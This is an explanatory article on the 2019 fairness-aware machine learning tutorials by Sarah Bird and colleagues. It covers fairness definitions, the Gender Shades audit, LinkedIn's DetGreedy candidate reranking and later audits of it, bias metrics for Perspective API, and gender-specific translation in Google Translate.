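# Sarah Bird's 2019 tutorials on fairness-aware machine learning in industry

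## The three tutorials and the process they taught

Fairness-aware machine learning is the practice of building and checking machine-learning systems so that they do not treat groups of people differently without a good reason. In 2019 the computer scientist Sarah Bird and colleagues from Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft taught a half-day tutorial on how companies do this. They gave it three times, at research conferences on search, the web and data mining.

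| Conference | Date and place | Listed presenters |
|---|---|---|
| WSDM (Web Search and Data Mining) | 11 February, Melbourne | Bird, Krishnaram Kenthapadi (LinkedIn), Emre Kıcıman (Microsoft), Margaret Mitchell (Google) |
| WWW (The Web Conference) | 14 May, San Francisco | Bird, Kenthapadi, Kıcıman, Ben Packer (Google) |
| KDD (Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining) | 4 August, Anchorage | Bird, Sahin Cem Geyik (LinkedIn), Kıcıman, Mitchell, Mehrnoosh Sameki (Microsoft) |

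The Melbourne names come from Microsoft (2019), whose schedule does not separate authors from speakers. The official programme for the San Francisco conference, IW3C2's *Tutorials*, lists Bird, Kenthapadi, Kıcıman, Mitchell and Ben Hutchinson of Google as organisers. The same five wrote the KDD version. The slides do not show who presented which part, so their content is best read as the authors' joint view.

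Bird changed employers around the time of the first tutorial. The record of the WSDM paper lists her at Facebook, and the WWW and KDD slides list her at Microsoft. In April 2019 she was a principal program manager there, according to O'Reilly's *Sarah Bird* (2019), and led the development of responsible AI tools in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for building models. She also sat on Aether, the company's internal committee on responsible AI. The biography on the KDD page by Bird, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) still lists her at Facebook in August, but it is out of date. It closely matches the Facebook-era biography in ISC's *Sarah Bird* and mentions nothing after 2018. She had also worked on fairness at Facebook, as a founding member of its AI ethics group, and is now Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI at Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Sarah Bird*.

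### How a model comes to treat groups differently

Engineers build a machine-learning model by collecting past examples and using an algorithm to adjust the model until its outputs fit them. If a firm has mostly hired men for a post, a model fitted to its hiring records will tend to rank men higher. Deleting the column for sex may not help much, because hobbies, schools and gaps in employment carry some of the same information. Bird, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* that models can amplify such a bias as well as copy it. If the firm trusts the ranking, it will interview fewer women, and its next round of training data will be more lopsided.

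Protected attributes are characteristics, such as sex, race and age, for which the law or a company's policy forbids unjustified differences in treatment. The slides cite *Algorithmic bias in practice*, a 2019 tutorial by Henriette Cramer and colleagues, and distinguish two kinds of harm to the groups these attributes define. In a harm of allocation, a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan. A hiring tool that ranks women too low causes this harm. In a harm of representation, a system reinforces a stereotype or a group's low standing, as when an image search for "CEO" returns almost only men. A team that looks only at outcomes such as hires or loans can miss the second kind of harm, because the search doesn't deny anyone a job.

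Deciding whether a system is fair also requires a definition of fairness, and the common definitions conflict. Demographic parity means every group receives the favourable result at the same rate. Equal opportunity means *qualified* members of every group receive it at the same rate. Predictive parity means people given the same score turn out to be qualified equally often, whatever their group.

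In an invented example of the conflict, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A perfect model picks the 70 qualified people. It satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity, but it fails demographic parity because it picks 50% of the men and 20% of the women. To pick 35 people from each group instead, the firm must turn away 15 qualified men and take 15 unqualified women. This satisfies demographic parity but fails equal opportunity, because the firm picks all of the qualified women and only 70% of the qualified men.

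Real models make mistakes, and then the other two definitions conflict as well. Suppose a model finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of its picks in each group are qualified. It rejects 50 men, of whom 10 are qualified, and 80 women, of whom 4 are. Equal opportunity holds, but a rejected man is four times as likely as a rejected woman to have been qualified, so the same result means different things for the two groups. Engineering can't remove this conflict while the share of qualified people differs between the groups and the model is imperfect, so somebody has to choose between the definitions.

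Data can mislead a model even where nobody has discriminated. The slides distinguish five kinds of data bias:

- Population bias: the people in the data differ from the people the system will serve. A social network with mostly young users is a poor guide to what pensioners want.
- Behavioural bias: people act differently from one platform or setting to another. The same emoji looks different on different phones, and people use it differently as a result.
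- Content production bias: groups differ in how they write and what they post. A model that has mostly seen one dialect will misread another.
- Linking bias: a network of connections depends on how one draws it. Someone may have hundreds of listed friends and exchange messages with five.
- Temporal bias: users and their habits change. After a redesign, last year's clicks describe a product that no longer exists.

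### Gender Shades

The slides open with a case from the year before. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ sold them. The existing test sets were no use for comparing skin types, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale. These are the shares of faces that each service got wrong:

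| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The services classified between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces in the set correctly. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could have thought its product was ready for sale. Splitting the results by sex alone, or by skin type alone, would have shown part of the gap but not how much of it came from errors on one group.

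To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the errors, *Gender Shades* looks at South Africa separately. The pictures there were comparable in resolution to the European ones, and the members of parliament varied most in skin type. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in the South African set and no one in the other three groups.

The gap is better established than its cause. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a recent audit of two image generators, traces the errors partly to imbalanced training data. This is likely, but the audit could not establish it because the companies had not disclosed their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru were also cautious about skin colour as the explanation, and suggested that skin colour might correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training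 data.

The audit dates from April and May 2017, and its figures were out of date before the first tutorial began. Raji and Buolamwini retested the services in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. In June 2022 Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its face service would stop inferring gender, age and emotional state. It closed these features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using them, but kept them for controlled use in tools for people with disabilities, such as Seeing AI. Bird wrote the post, as Fortune (2022) reported. Its reasons mostly concern misuse, including stereotyping and unfair denial of services,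 which better accuracy would not have resolved.

The problem has outlasted the versions that Buolamwini and Gebru tested. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) trained new gender classifiers on widely used face datasets and again found gaps between groups.

### Eight steps and an invented job service

In Gender Shades, outsiders found a fault in a finished product. The tutorial's main recommendation was "fairness by design", meaning that a company considers fairness from the start of a product instead of after building it. The tutorial divided this into eight steps. The first four come before any measurement: set the product's goals, involve the right people, identify the stakeholders, and select a fairness approach. The other four are to evaluate the system, mitigate the problems, monitor the live product with a plan for escalation, and provide for auditing.

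The WWW slides work through the steps with an invented service that recommends jobs. The choice of goal matters because the service can aim for clicks, applications or hires, and a list that does well on one of these may do badly on another. Engineers are also unlikely to know employment law or how different people look for work, so the team needs colleagues who do. *Algorithmic bias in practice* recommends persuading those colleagues to take part with different arguments for different people, including a better product for a wider audience, social responsibility, the law and competition.

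The stakeholders in a job recommender include job seekers and employers, and the team has to ask how the service could harm each of them before it can select a fairness approach. It could require that men and women see each type of job equally often, which is demographic parity. Or it could require that the recommendations be equally useful to both, even if the lists differ. The invented service fails the second requirement because its recommendations are less useful to men than to women. To find such a fault, the team has to break its results down by group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

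In the first version of the example, the training data includes too few men for the model to learn what they want, so its suggestions for them are poor. This is population bias, and the remedy is more data about men.

In the second version, the training data are balanced, but the service has few vacancies of the kind that men click on. More data would not help, because even a model that predicts men's preferences accurately may have no suitable jobs to show them. Reordering the results after the model has scored them, as LinkedIn did in its search for job candidates, would not help either. The remedy is business outreach to employers to bring in the missing vacancies. Because the symptom is the same in both versions, an engineer who has only a dashboard and a training script could spend months on the wrong repair.

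This is the most useful part of the process, and it explains why the steps about goals and people come first. If a modelling team notices a gap, a sales team will not look for new employers unless someone with authority over both teams has already agreed that the gap matters.

However, the example takes men's clicks as evidence of what men want. Clicks also depend on what the service shows people and on the ideas they grew up with about which jobs are for men. A service that matched vacancies perfectly to past clicks could be equally useful to both sexes and still steer women toward nursing and men toward engineering. It might pass the chosen fairness test while causing representational harm. Evaluation can't catch this harm if the team never considered it when choosing the approach.

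The last two steps concern what happens after the repair. Users and vacancies change, so a service that was fair at launch can become unfair, and the team has to keep measuring. It also needs to decide in advance who will make decisions when something goes wrong. The slides include the question of what happens if someone finds a fault the night before launch. Without a plan, the decision is likely to fall to whoever is most committed to the launch date. A plan written well ahead can name a person with the power to delay, which is very hard to arrange at the last minute. Auditing then gives people outside the team a way to check its work. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies' cooperation because the services they tested were on public sale. An outsider would find a job recommender much harder to test, since each user sees a different list and only the company holds the records.

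The August KDD slides replace the job example with a survey of software tools for measuring and reducing bias. The tools have an obvious appeal because an engineer can install one the same week. But they mainly compare a model's results across groups. They would have reported the same gap in both versions of the job service, and the example showed that a team cannot decide what to do from the gap alone.

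### What the authors concluded

The authors concluded that ordinary good practice, such as using representative data and testing properly, removes much unfairness, and that fairness need not reduce performance. They also said that much of the fairness research at the time was "not that useful in practice".

These claims deserve some weight because they come from people who had done the work. But those people were also employees describing their own companies' products, in case studies the companies were willing to make public. Companies are less likely to allow this for cases that went badly.

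The claim about good practice fits what happened after Gender Shades. Three companies sharply reduced their errors within months, which suggests that the repair was not very hard and that they could have made it earlier if they had had a reason to look. Good practice may remove much unfairness, but companies may need to be embarrassed into applying it.

Whether fairness reduces performance depends on the source of the unfairness. If a model performs badly for men because its training data includes too few of them, more data on men helps them and need not hurt anyone. In the hiring example above, the perfect model could reach demographic parity only by replacing 15 qualified people with 15 unqualified ones, which lowers accuracy by any measure. The claim that fairness "need not" reduce performance is therefore right, but it doesn't cover the harder cases, in which the groups really differ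 in the data and a company wants equal results anyway.

The remark about research is the hardest to judge. It could mean that the methods don't work outside the laboratory, or that they solve problems companies don't have. The list of unsolved problems suggests the second reading, because few of its items call for a better algorithm. They include how a team can identify harms, and when it should aim for equal treatment and when for equal outcomes. Others are whether the team's chosen metrics will lead to the results it wants, how to tell whether a data collection method suits the task, and how to fix harmful behaviour quickly once it appears.

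The list also includes missing data on protected attributes, which undermines much of the rest. Every definition of fairness given above compares rates between groups, so a company that does not know its users' race cannot calculate any of them by race. Many companies don't ask, for reasons of law, privacy or caution. Buolamwini and Gebru got around this by labelling 1,270 faces by hand, using two gender categories that they called reductionist. A service with hundreds of millions of users can hardly do the same, and many users would object.

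## LinkedIn's search for job candidates

LinkedIn sells employers a tool called Recruiter, which searches LinkedIn's members for people to hire. A recruiter enters criteria such as job title, skills and location, and gets a ranked list. Hundreds of people may match, and the recruiter may contact a few from the first page and never see the rest. If the ranking model places women low, they can make up 40% of the people who match a search but get far less than 40% of the chances to be contacted.

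*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) described LinkedIn's remedy, which reorders the list of candidates after the model has scored them. Kenthapadi also co-organised the tutorial.

### Measuring the top of the list

The remedy requires a desired share for each group, which is the proportion of the top results that the group ought to hold. For each search, LinkedIn set this to the group's share of everyone who matched. If 40% of the matching people are women, then women should hold about 40% of both the top 25 places and the top 100.

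Skew measures how far a list misses the target:

skew = ln(share of the top results ÷ desired share)

A skew of zero means the group's actual and desired shares are equal, and a negative skew means the group has too few places. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so a group with twice its desired share has a skew of 0.69 and a group with half its desired share has −0.69. In the paper's example, men are 40% of the matches but hold only 20 of the top 100 places, which gives ln(0.5), or about −0.69. The paper gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.

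MinSkew is the skew of the most underrepresented group, and MinSkew@100 is its value in the top 100. When MinSkew is averaged across searches, a search that underrepresents men therefore doesn't cancel out one that underrepresents women. Pure chance also produces a negative average. For random draws of 100 people from a large pool that is 30% women, the average MinSkew would be roughly −0.1.

### How DetGreedy fills the list

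LinkedIn deployed an algorithm called DetGreedy, which fills the list from the top, one place at a time. At each place, it calculates the minimum and maximum number of candidates for every group by multiplying the group's desired share by the number of places so far, then rounding down for the minimum and up for the maximum. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, DetGreedy takes that group's best remaining candidate. If several groups are, it takes the highest-scoring candidate among them. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group still under its maximum.

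Suppose the desired shares are 60% men and 40% women. The men score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the women score 0.82 and 0.70. Ranking by score alone puts one woman in the top five, in fourth place. DetGreedy does this instead:

| Place | Minimum number of men | Minimum number of women | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man, 0.95 | Highest score |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Man, 0.90 | Highest score |
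| 3 | 1 | 1 | Woman, 0.82 | Women are one short |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Man, 0.85 | Highest score |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Woman, 0.70 | Women are one short |

The first woman moves up one place, and the second takes fifth place from a man who scored 0.80. The women's skew in the top five rises from −0.69 to zero.

DetGreedy can fail only when two groups need the same place. With two groups this can't happen, because their exact shares add up to the number of places filled so far, so both can't be behind at once. With three groups, if two are behind, the third must be ahead by the same total. Its maximum keeps it less than one place ahead, so the other two are less than one place behind in total. Both could then need the next place only if their desired shares added up to more than 100%, which is impossible.

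The argument fails with four groups, because two groups can then both receive places before they are due. For example, if the desired shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two small groups have the best scores, the small groups take the first two places. At the third place, both large groups are due one person (3 × 0.4 is 1.2, which rounds down to 1), but only one person can take it.

DetGreedy therefore always meets the minimums for gender alone, as long as the search doesn't run out of men or women. Combining three gender categories with three age bands would make nine groups, and DetGreedy would no longer be guaranteed to meet the minimums. Geyik and colleagues also designed a sorting method that meets them for any number of groups. They chose DetGreedy because it was simple and, in simulations, kept higher-scoring candidates near the top than their other three methods did.

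### The 2018 test

LinkedIn ran an A/B test on hundreds of thousands of recruiters in 2018. A random half saw reordered lists, and the rest saw the model's own order. The test lasted three weeks according to the paper, but two according to the tutorial's slides.

In the paper, a search counts as representative if no gender falls below its minimum at any point in the list. By that standard, 33% of searches were representative in the model's own order, and 95% were with DetGreedy. Average MinSkew@100 was −0.259 without the reordering and −0.011 with it, which means the worst-off gender went from about 77% of its desired share to about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted each differed by no more than 1%, and neither difference was statistically significant. LinkedIn then deployed the method to all Recruiter users.

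The fairness result is not very surprising, since DetGreedy enforces the same minimums that the test checks. The business result is the more important finding, because a manager who feared that reordering would make the product worse could look at a large experiment that showed no sign of harm.

But the total number of messages doesn't show who received them. The totals could have been the same even if recruiters had skipped the women who now appeared higher up. The test showed that the worse-represented gender became more visible, but not that anyone got a job as a result. MinSkew also doesn't show which gender was worse represented in a given search.

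### Why LinkedIn reordered the results instead of retraining the model

Reordering is a form of post-processing, and Geyik and colleagues give practical reasons for preferring it to changing the data or the training. It works with any model, so engineers can replace the model and keep the reordering. It can also run as a separate service. Other rules change the list after the model has scored it, for example by removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, and these changes might undo a correction made earlier. In their experience, reordering was also easier than removing bias from the data, where other features can stand in for gender.

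These are good reasons for a company with many models and many teams. But reordering the results doesn't fix the cause of the disparity. In the tutorial's invented job service, the right fix depended on why the results were worse for men. DetGreedy reorders candidates the same way whether the model has learned a prejudice, has too little data on women, or correctly predicts that some candidates are less likely to reply. The paper calls the method a "fail-safe" that can be used alongside other fixes. That seems right, but a team has less reason to look for the cause once its dashboard shows a disparity close to zero.

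The method also depends on the assumption, stated in the paper, that everyone who matches a search is qualified. This assumption lets LinkedIn call the result equal opportunity, because that standard compares only qualified people.

The assumption that the people who match a search are the qualified ones is shaky. *How LinkedIn Uses Machine Learning in its Recruiter Recommendation Systems* (KDnuggets, 2020) reports that searches for dentists at one time returned software engineers, because the models favoured people who were looking for work. Searches can also miss qualified people. Thier (2022), in *Corporate America is still too male*, reported that a LinkedIn vice president told Fortune that women tend to list soft skills on their profiles while men lean toward technical ones. A search for technical skills would then miss women who have them but don't list them.

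Suppose 300 women and 700 men can do a job, but the search finds only 150 of the women and all of the men. Women are 30% of the qualified people but about 18% of the matches. DetGreedy would give women about 18% of the top places, which makes the skew zero, so the dashboard would show the search as fair.

### What LinkedIn asked of its models in 2023

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) described a broader company policy that splits fairness into "equal AI treatment" and "product equity". Equal treatment is the default requirement for every model. For models that distribute scarce opportunities, including Recruiter's, it means predictive parity, so a score must mean the same thing for every group. Product equity covers deliberate efforts to change outcomes, including the reordering of candidates, which had a different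 status in 2019.

The two aims conflict whenever scores are accurate and their distribution differs between groups. In the worked example, the woman in fifth place scored 0.70 and the man she displaced scored 0.80. If those scores mean the same thing for both sexes, he was the more likely match, but the list ranks her above him to meet the desired shares. If the model had scored women too low, there might be no conflict, because correcting her score could have moved her above him.

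LinkedIn argues for the split on the grounds that engineers shouldn't choose between these aims, since they rarely know enough about the product and the people it affects. This closely matches the tutorial's advice to settle goals before anyone builds a model. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that predictive parity can preserve the status quo. A group that has rarely used the site will have few recorded successes, so a qualified member may get a low score and never be shown. They suggest setting aside a small part of the traffic, such as 5% of sessions, to show people whom the model may have underrated.

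The policy also restricts using gender or race to correct a model, partly because the law offers no clear procedure for it. Engineers must first look for the cause of a gap, then try remedies that don't need demographic data, and use such data only as a last resort. The published case involved a feature that recommends profiles. Women were forming more connections than men with the same scores, so the model was underrating them. The best remedy that ignored gender cut the gap only from 13.3% to 10.7%. Adjusting the scores by gender closed the gap in offline tests and raised clicks and other activity on the recommended profiles by 2% in a live test.

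Reordering candidates is legally sensitive because a man can lose his place to a lower-scoring woman because of his sex. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of sex or race, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups need not meet a higher standard of proof. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) notes that how hiring law applies to ranking software is still unsettled, and points to *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over automated screening.

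### The outside audit

Behzad and colleagues ran their audit between December 2024 and May 2025, without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. The product had changed a good deal since the 2018 test. In 2022 LinkedIn introduced "Diversity Nudges", which show recruiters the ratio of men to women in a search and suggest ways to widen the search. In October 2023 it unveiled an AI-driven version of Recruiter (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023, *LinkedIn unveils platform for recruiters that uses AI to find better candidates*). The audit appeared in November 2025, and a version followed in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

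The auditors used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that costs $170 a month, because LinkedIn sells the full product only to established companies. They collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. Forty searches used plain job titles, such as "civil engineer", in the New York area, and the auditors saved the top 200 results from each. The other 38 were detailed searches based on real job advertisements. The auditors narrowed these until they could collect every result, because a complete list gives a direct estimate of the desired share.

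The auditors inferred gender from first names, mostly using US government records of baby names. When two of them labeled 5,700 profiles by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 95% of the time. Race was much harder to infer. Even with only two categories, non-Hispanic white and everyone else, the labels matched 72% of the time. The audit found no consistent pattern by race, but it could easily have missed one because the labels were so poor.

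For gender, women were short of their share near the top of nearly every detailed search, and most of the gap had faded by about the 75th place. The auditors also estimated the average MinSkew across 72 searches:

| Top results | Average MinSkew | Worst-off gender's places, relative to its desired share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | about 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | about 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | about 78% |
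| 100 | −0.213 | about 81% |

All four are significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn reported for the top 100 in 2018, but that is a very demanding standard. When the auditors put candidates in random order, women's average skew in the top 100 was −0.072 and men's was −0.037, so a ranking with no bias would also miss that standard. The 72 searches must also include many of the plain job titles, for which nobody knew the true desired share.

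The problem looks smaller when compared with random order. In the top 25 results of the detailed searches, women fell 4.6 percentage points short of their share, and men 1.1 points. (Both can fall short because some places went to people without a gender label.) In random order, across all the searches, the shortfalls were 2.7 points for women and 3.1 for men. On average, women's shortfall was therefore about two points greater than chance would produce, or half a person on a page of 25, but the gaps were widest in the first few places, where recruiters look most.

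When the auditors repeated a search over five days, women also dropped out of the top 25 about seven percentage points more often than men. They found no such difference in the top 75 or top 100.

The audit has other limits. Recruiter Lite hides the details of people outside the account holder's network, and a recruiter with different contacts would see different lists. Only 12 searches had less than 1% of candidates hidden, and 11 of those were for jobs in software, data, design or AI research, so women's low ranking in those searches may not hold for other work. Among the plain job titles, men rather than women were missing from the early results for human resources managers and interior designers.

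### Whether the 2019 method still runs

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still does some reordering by demographic group, because the gaps get smaller further down the list. This is weak evidence, since gaps get smaller down almost any list as the sample grows and looks more like the pool it comes from. One of the cleanest searches had only 111 candidates, so its top 100 was nearly the whole pool.

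The appendix that tests for gender-based reordering in the plain job titles has a similar difficulty. One of its two estimates of the desired share is the gender make-up of the top 200 results, so the gap must close by the 200th place if everyone has a label. The other is each occupation's gender split in the national workforce, which may be far from that of LinkedIn members in New York. For race, the auditors mention that the groups may simply have similar scores, which could also be true of men and women.

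DetGreedy as published in 2019 probably did not produce the lists that the auditors saw, unless the estimates of the desired share were badly off. The method never lets a group fall a whole place below its desired share, so the skew in the top 100 should be close to zero for any group of reasonable size. Wrong labels would move the measured skew away from zero, but not by enough to explain the audit's MinSkew of −0.213. With 30 women in a perfectly representative top 100, random errors in 5% of the labels would produce an average MinSkew of about −0.04.

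The first few places are weaker evidence. If women's desired share is 20%, their minimum is zero until the fifth place, so DetGreedy itself can leave them out of the top four. The auditors corrected for people coming in whole numbers, but they compared each list with the best possible balance, while DetGreedy guarantees only the minimum. A better test would count how often a group fell below that minimum, as LinkedIn did to get its 95% figure.

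None of this shows that LinkedIn dropped the method. It may run in the full Recruiter but not in the Lite version, or it may balance a list that includes the hidden candidates. A later step might also reshuffle the results, perhaps to show recruiters new candidates each day. LinkedIn's own statements don't settle whether it still uses the method. In *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features*, its 2022 announcement of the nudges, LinkedIn said it had "always done our best to provide representative results" but didn't name a method. The auditors asked LinkedIn to document which reordering steps it now uses.

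## Bias tests, translation, cameras and chatbots at Google and Microsoft

LinkedIn could check its remedy by counting who held which places on a list. The tutorial's cases from Google and Microsoft mostly involve language and images, where a team first has to work out what a fault looks like and then find examples of it. Bird and her co-authors taught five kinds of test for this:

- Targeted tests: the team checks for one particular fault that it already suspects.
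- Quick tests: these are cheap enough to repeat every time the model changes.
- Comprehensive tests: these include enough examples of every group, and of combinations such as older women, to give a reliable result for each.
- Ecologically valid tests: these use the mix of cases that the product will meet in real use.
- Adversarial tests: the team searches for failures that are rare but severe.

One of the tutorial's hypothetical products is a comment filter for a song-lyrics site. The filter may miss abuse, or it may censor people who use LGBT terms positively. A targeted test for such censorship could use friendly sentences such as "this song helped me tell my parents I'm gay". Twenty of these would make a quick test, while a comprehensive test would need hundreds of harmless and abusive comments about each group. An ecologically valid test would use comments sampled from the site itself,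 where people quote lyrics, some of which contain slurs. Adversarial testers would try to get abuse past the filter, for example by misspelling abusive words.

No single test set can do all of this. If one comment in a thousand mentions transgender people, a representative sample of 10,000 comments contains about ten that do. That is too few to distinguish a filter that wrongly removes 10% of such comments from one that wrongly removes 30%. A balanced set includes enough of them to measure the difference, but it doesn't show how often real users will run into the fault.

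The team also has to decide which kind of error is worse for its product. The slides contrast blurring private images with filtering spam. If blurring software misses a bank card in a photograph, a stranger may misuse the card, while an unnecessary blur only spoils a picture, so false negatives are worse. In spam filtering, false positives are worse, because a lost message from a friend may matter a lot and an unwanted advert is a small nuisance.

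The lyrics filter is harder than either, because both kinds of error can hurt the same people. A strict filter protects gay users from abuse but also deletes more of what they write about themselves.

### Three measures for a toxicity detector

Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is a real filter of this kind. It gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Each website that uses the service picks a threshold and acts on comments that score above it. A bias test may therefore give different results at different thresholds.

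Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, avoided this by measuring how well the model orders comments. Their paper appeared at the same San Francisco conference as the second tutorial. The measures build on AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what random ordering would achieve.

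To find bias against a group, Borkan and colleagues split the comments into those that mention the group (the subgroup) and all the rest (the background). "Positive" means toxic. They then calculate AUC on three different pairings:

| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Fault that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The model can't separate toxic from harmless comments about the group |
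| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) | Subgroup | Background | Harmless comments about the group score too high, which leads to false positives |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) | Background | Subgroup | Toxic comments about the group score too low, which leads to false negatives |

Suppose harmless comments about gay people score 0.60 and 0.75, and toxic ones 0.90 and 0.95. Among background comments, harmless ones score 0.10 and 0.20, and toxic ones 0.70 and 0.80. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1. The BPSN AUC is only 0.75, because in one of its four pairs the harmless comment scores higher (0.75) than the toxic one (0.70). No threshold can catch every toxic comment without also removing that harmless one. The AUC for all eight comments together still looks fine, at 0.94.

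The first version of Perspective had an extreme form of this fault. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 simple artificial sentences containing 50 identity terms. For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence containing the word was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. By the sixth version, the BPSN AUC had risen from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

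According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page from a machine learning course, Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels before release, but users still found the false positives. A second audit traced them to training data in which most comments with identity terms were labeled toxic. Jigsaw then added harmless comments that used the terms, mainly short ones, where the imbalance was worst. On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found a clear improvement among short ones but much less change when they included longer ones. Results did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, such as Black and Asian people.

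A model with a good AUC can still be biased. In the sixth version, "bisexual" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99, so harmless sentences with the word almost always scored below toxic ones. But the average equality gap, another measure in the paper, implies that they scored above other harmless sentences about 91% of the time. A site that removes only the highest-scoring comments would see little effect, but a site with a low threshold could delete harmless comments about bisexual people far more often than harmless comments in general.

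The bias also persisted after the repair. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It cites research from 2021 in which Perspective still flagged LGBTQIA+ content and African-American English too often, and later work in which the service missed hate that relies on background knowledge instead of explicit words. Nobody outside Jigsaw can establish why, because the company never documented who labelled the data. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026.

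### How Google Translate came to offer two translations

A translation can be biased even when the software interprets the original sentence correctly. The Turkish pronoun "o" means both "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" doesn't reveal the doctor's sex, but an English translation normally has to. Google Translate used to translate it as "he is a doctor", and the same sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". Either guess may be right in a single case, but over millions of translations they cause representational harm.

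In December 2018 Google began to show both versions, as Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, announced. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, explained the method, which had three steps:

1. Detect a gender-neutral query. A list of pronouns isn't enough, because Turkish often leaves them out: "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" without containing a word for either. Google trained a classifier on thousands of examples that people had judged. It estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.
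2. Generate both translations. Google divided its training data into feminine, masculine and ungendered examples, and trained the translation model to obey a token at the start of the sentence that requests a gender. With the male token, "o bir doktor" becomes "he is a doctor", and with the female token it becomes "she is a doctor". The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.
3. Check that the two translations differ only in gender. If one contains "really" and the other "actually", the user gets the single default translation instead.

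Most of the trouble came from the third step. The model had learned the two genders from different data and generated each translation separately, so the wording often differed for reasons unrelated to gender, and the strict check then rejected the pair. Users saw both versions for only about 60% of the queries that should have had them. Loosening the check would have raised that share, but users might then have read a difference in wording as a difference between men and women.

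When Google extended the method to more languages, it found that the system missed up to 40% of eligible queries and that each new source language needed its own classifier and human-judged examples. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, described a replacement that begins with an ordinary translation. If a gender-neutral sentence becomes "he is a doctor", a second model rewrites the translation as "she is a doctor", and a final check confirms that nothing else changed. Because the second version is an edit of the first, the two rarely differ in other wording. The new method also removed the need for a separate classifier when translating from a gender-neutral language into English.

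The rewriting model needed millions of paired sentences, which did not exist, so Google made them by swapping pronouns in English text. Some swaps are ambiguous ("her" can become "him" or "his"), so Google used a language model to choose the candidate that read best. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time. When Translate showed two versions, doing so was correct 97% of the time.

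Google also reported a "bias reduction", where bias means choosing a gender that the source doesn't specify. The figure is relative, so a fall from 90% of translations to 45% would count as a 50% reduction. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% under the old method to 95% under the new one, and for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian it was at least 90%. The old Turkish figure fits the 60% coverage Google reported in 2018, which is some reassurance, but Google didn't describe the test sentences in its post.

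Swapping pronouns works well in English, where little else in a sentence shows a person's gender. In Spanish, the articles, nouns and adjectives may all have to change. This is probably why Google's English-to-Spanish feature, released at the same time, still used the three-step approach.

Like LinkedIn's reordering, the 2020 method changes a model's output without correcting the bias in the model. Translate still produces a translation in which the doctor is a man, and the rewriter then adds one in which the doctor is a woman. Where the second version doesn't appear, users see only the masculine translation.

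### Gender in machine translation in 2025 and 2026

Google Translate now supports about 250 languages and has a billion users, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). It still offers feminine and masculine translations, according to Google's help page, but only in some languages, and in fewer languages for sentences than for single words. In 2018 Google also hoped to address non-binary gender, but the help page mentions only feminine and masculine translations.

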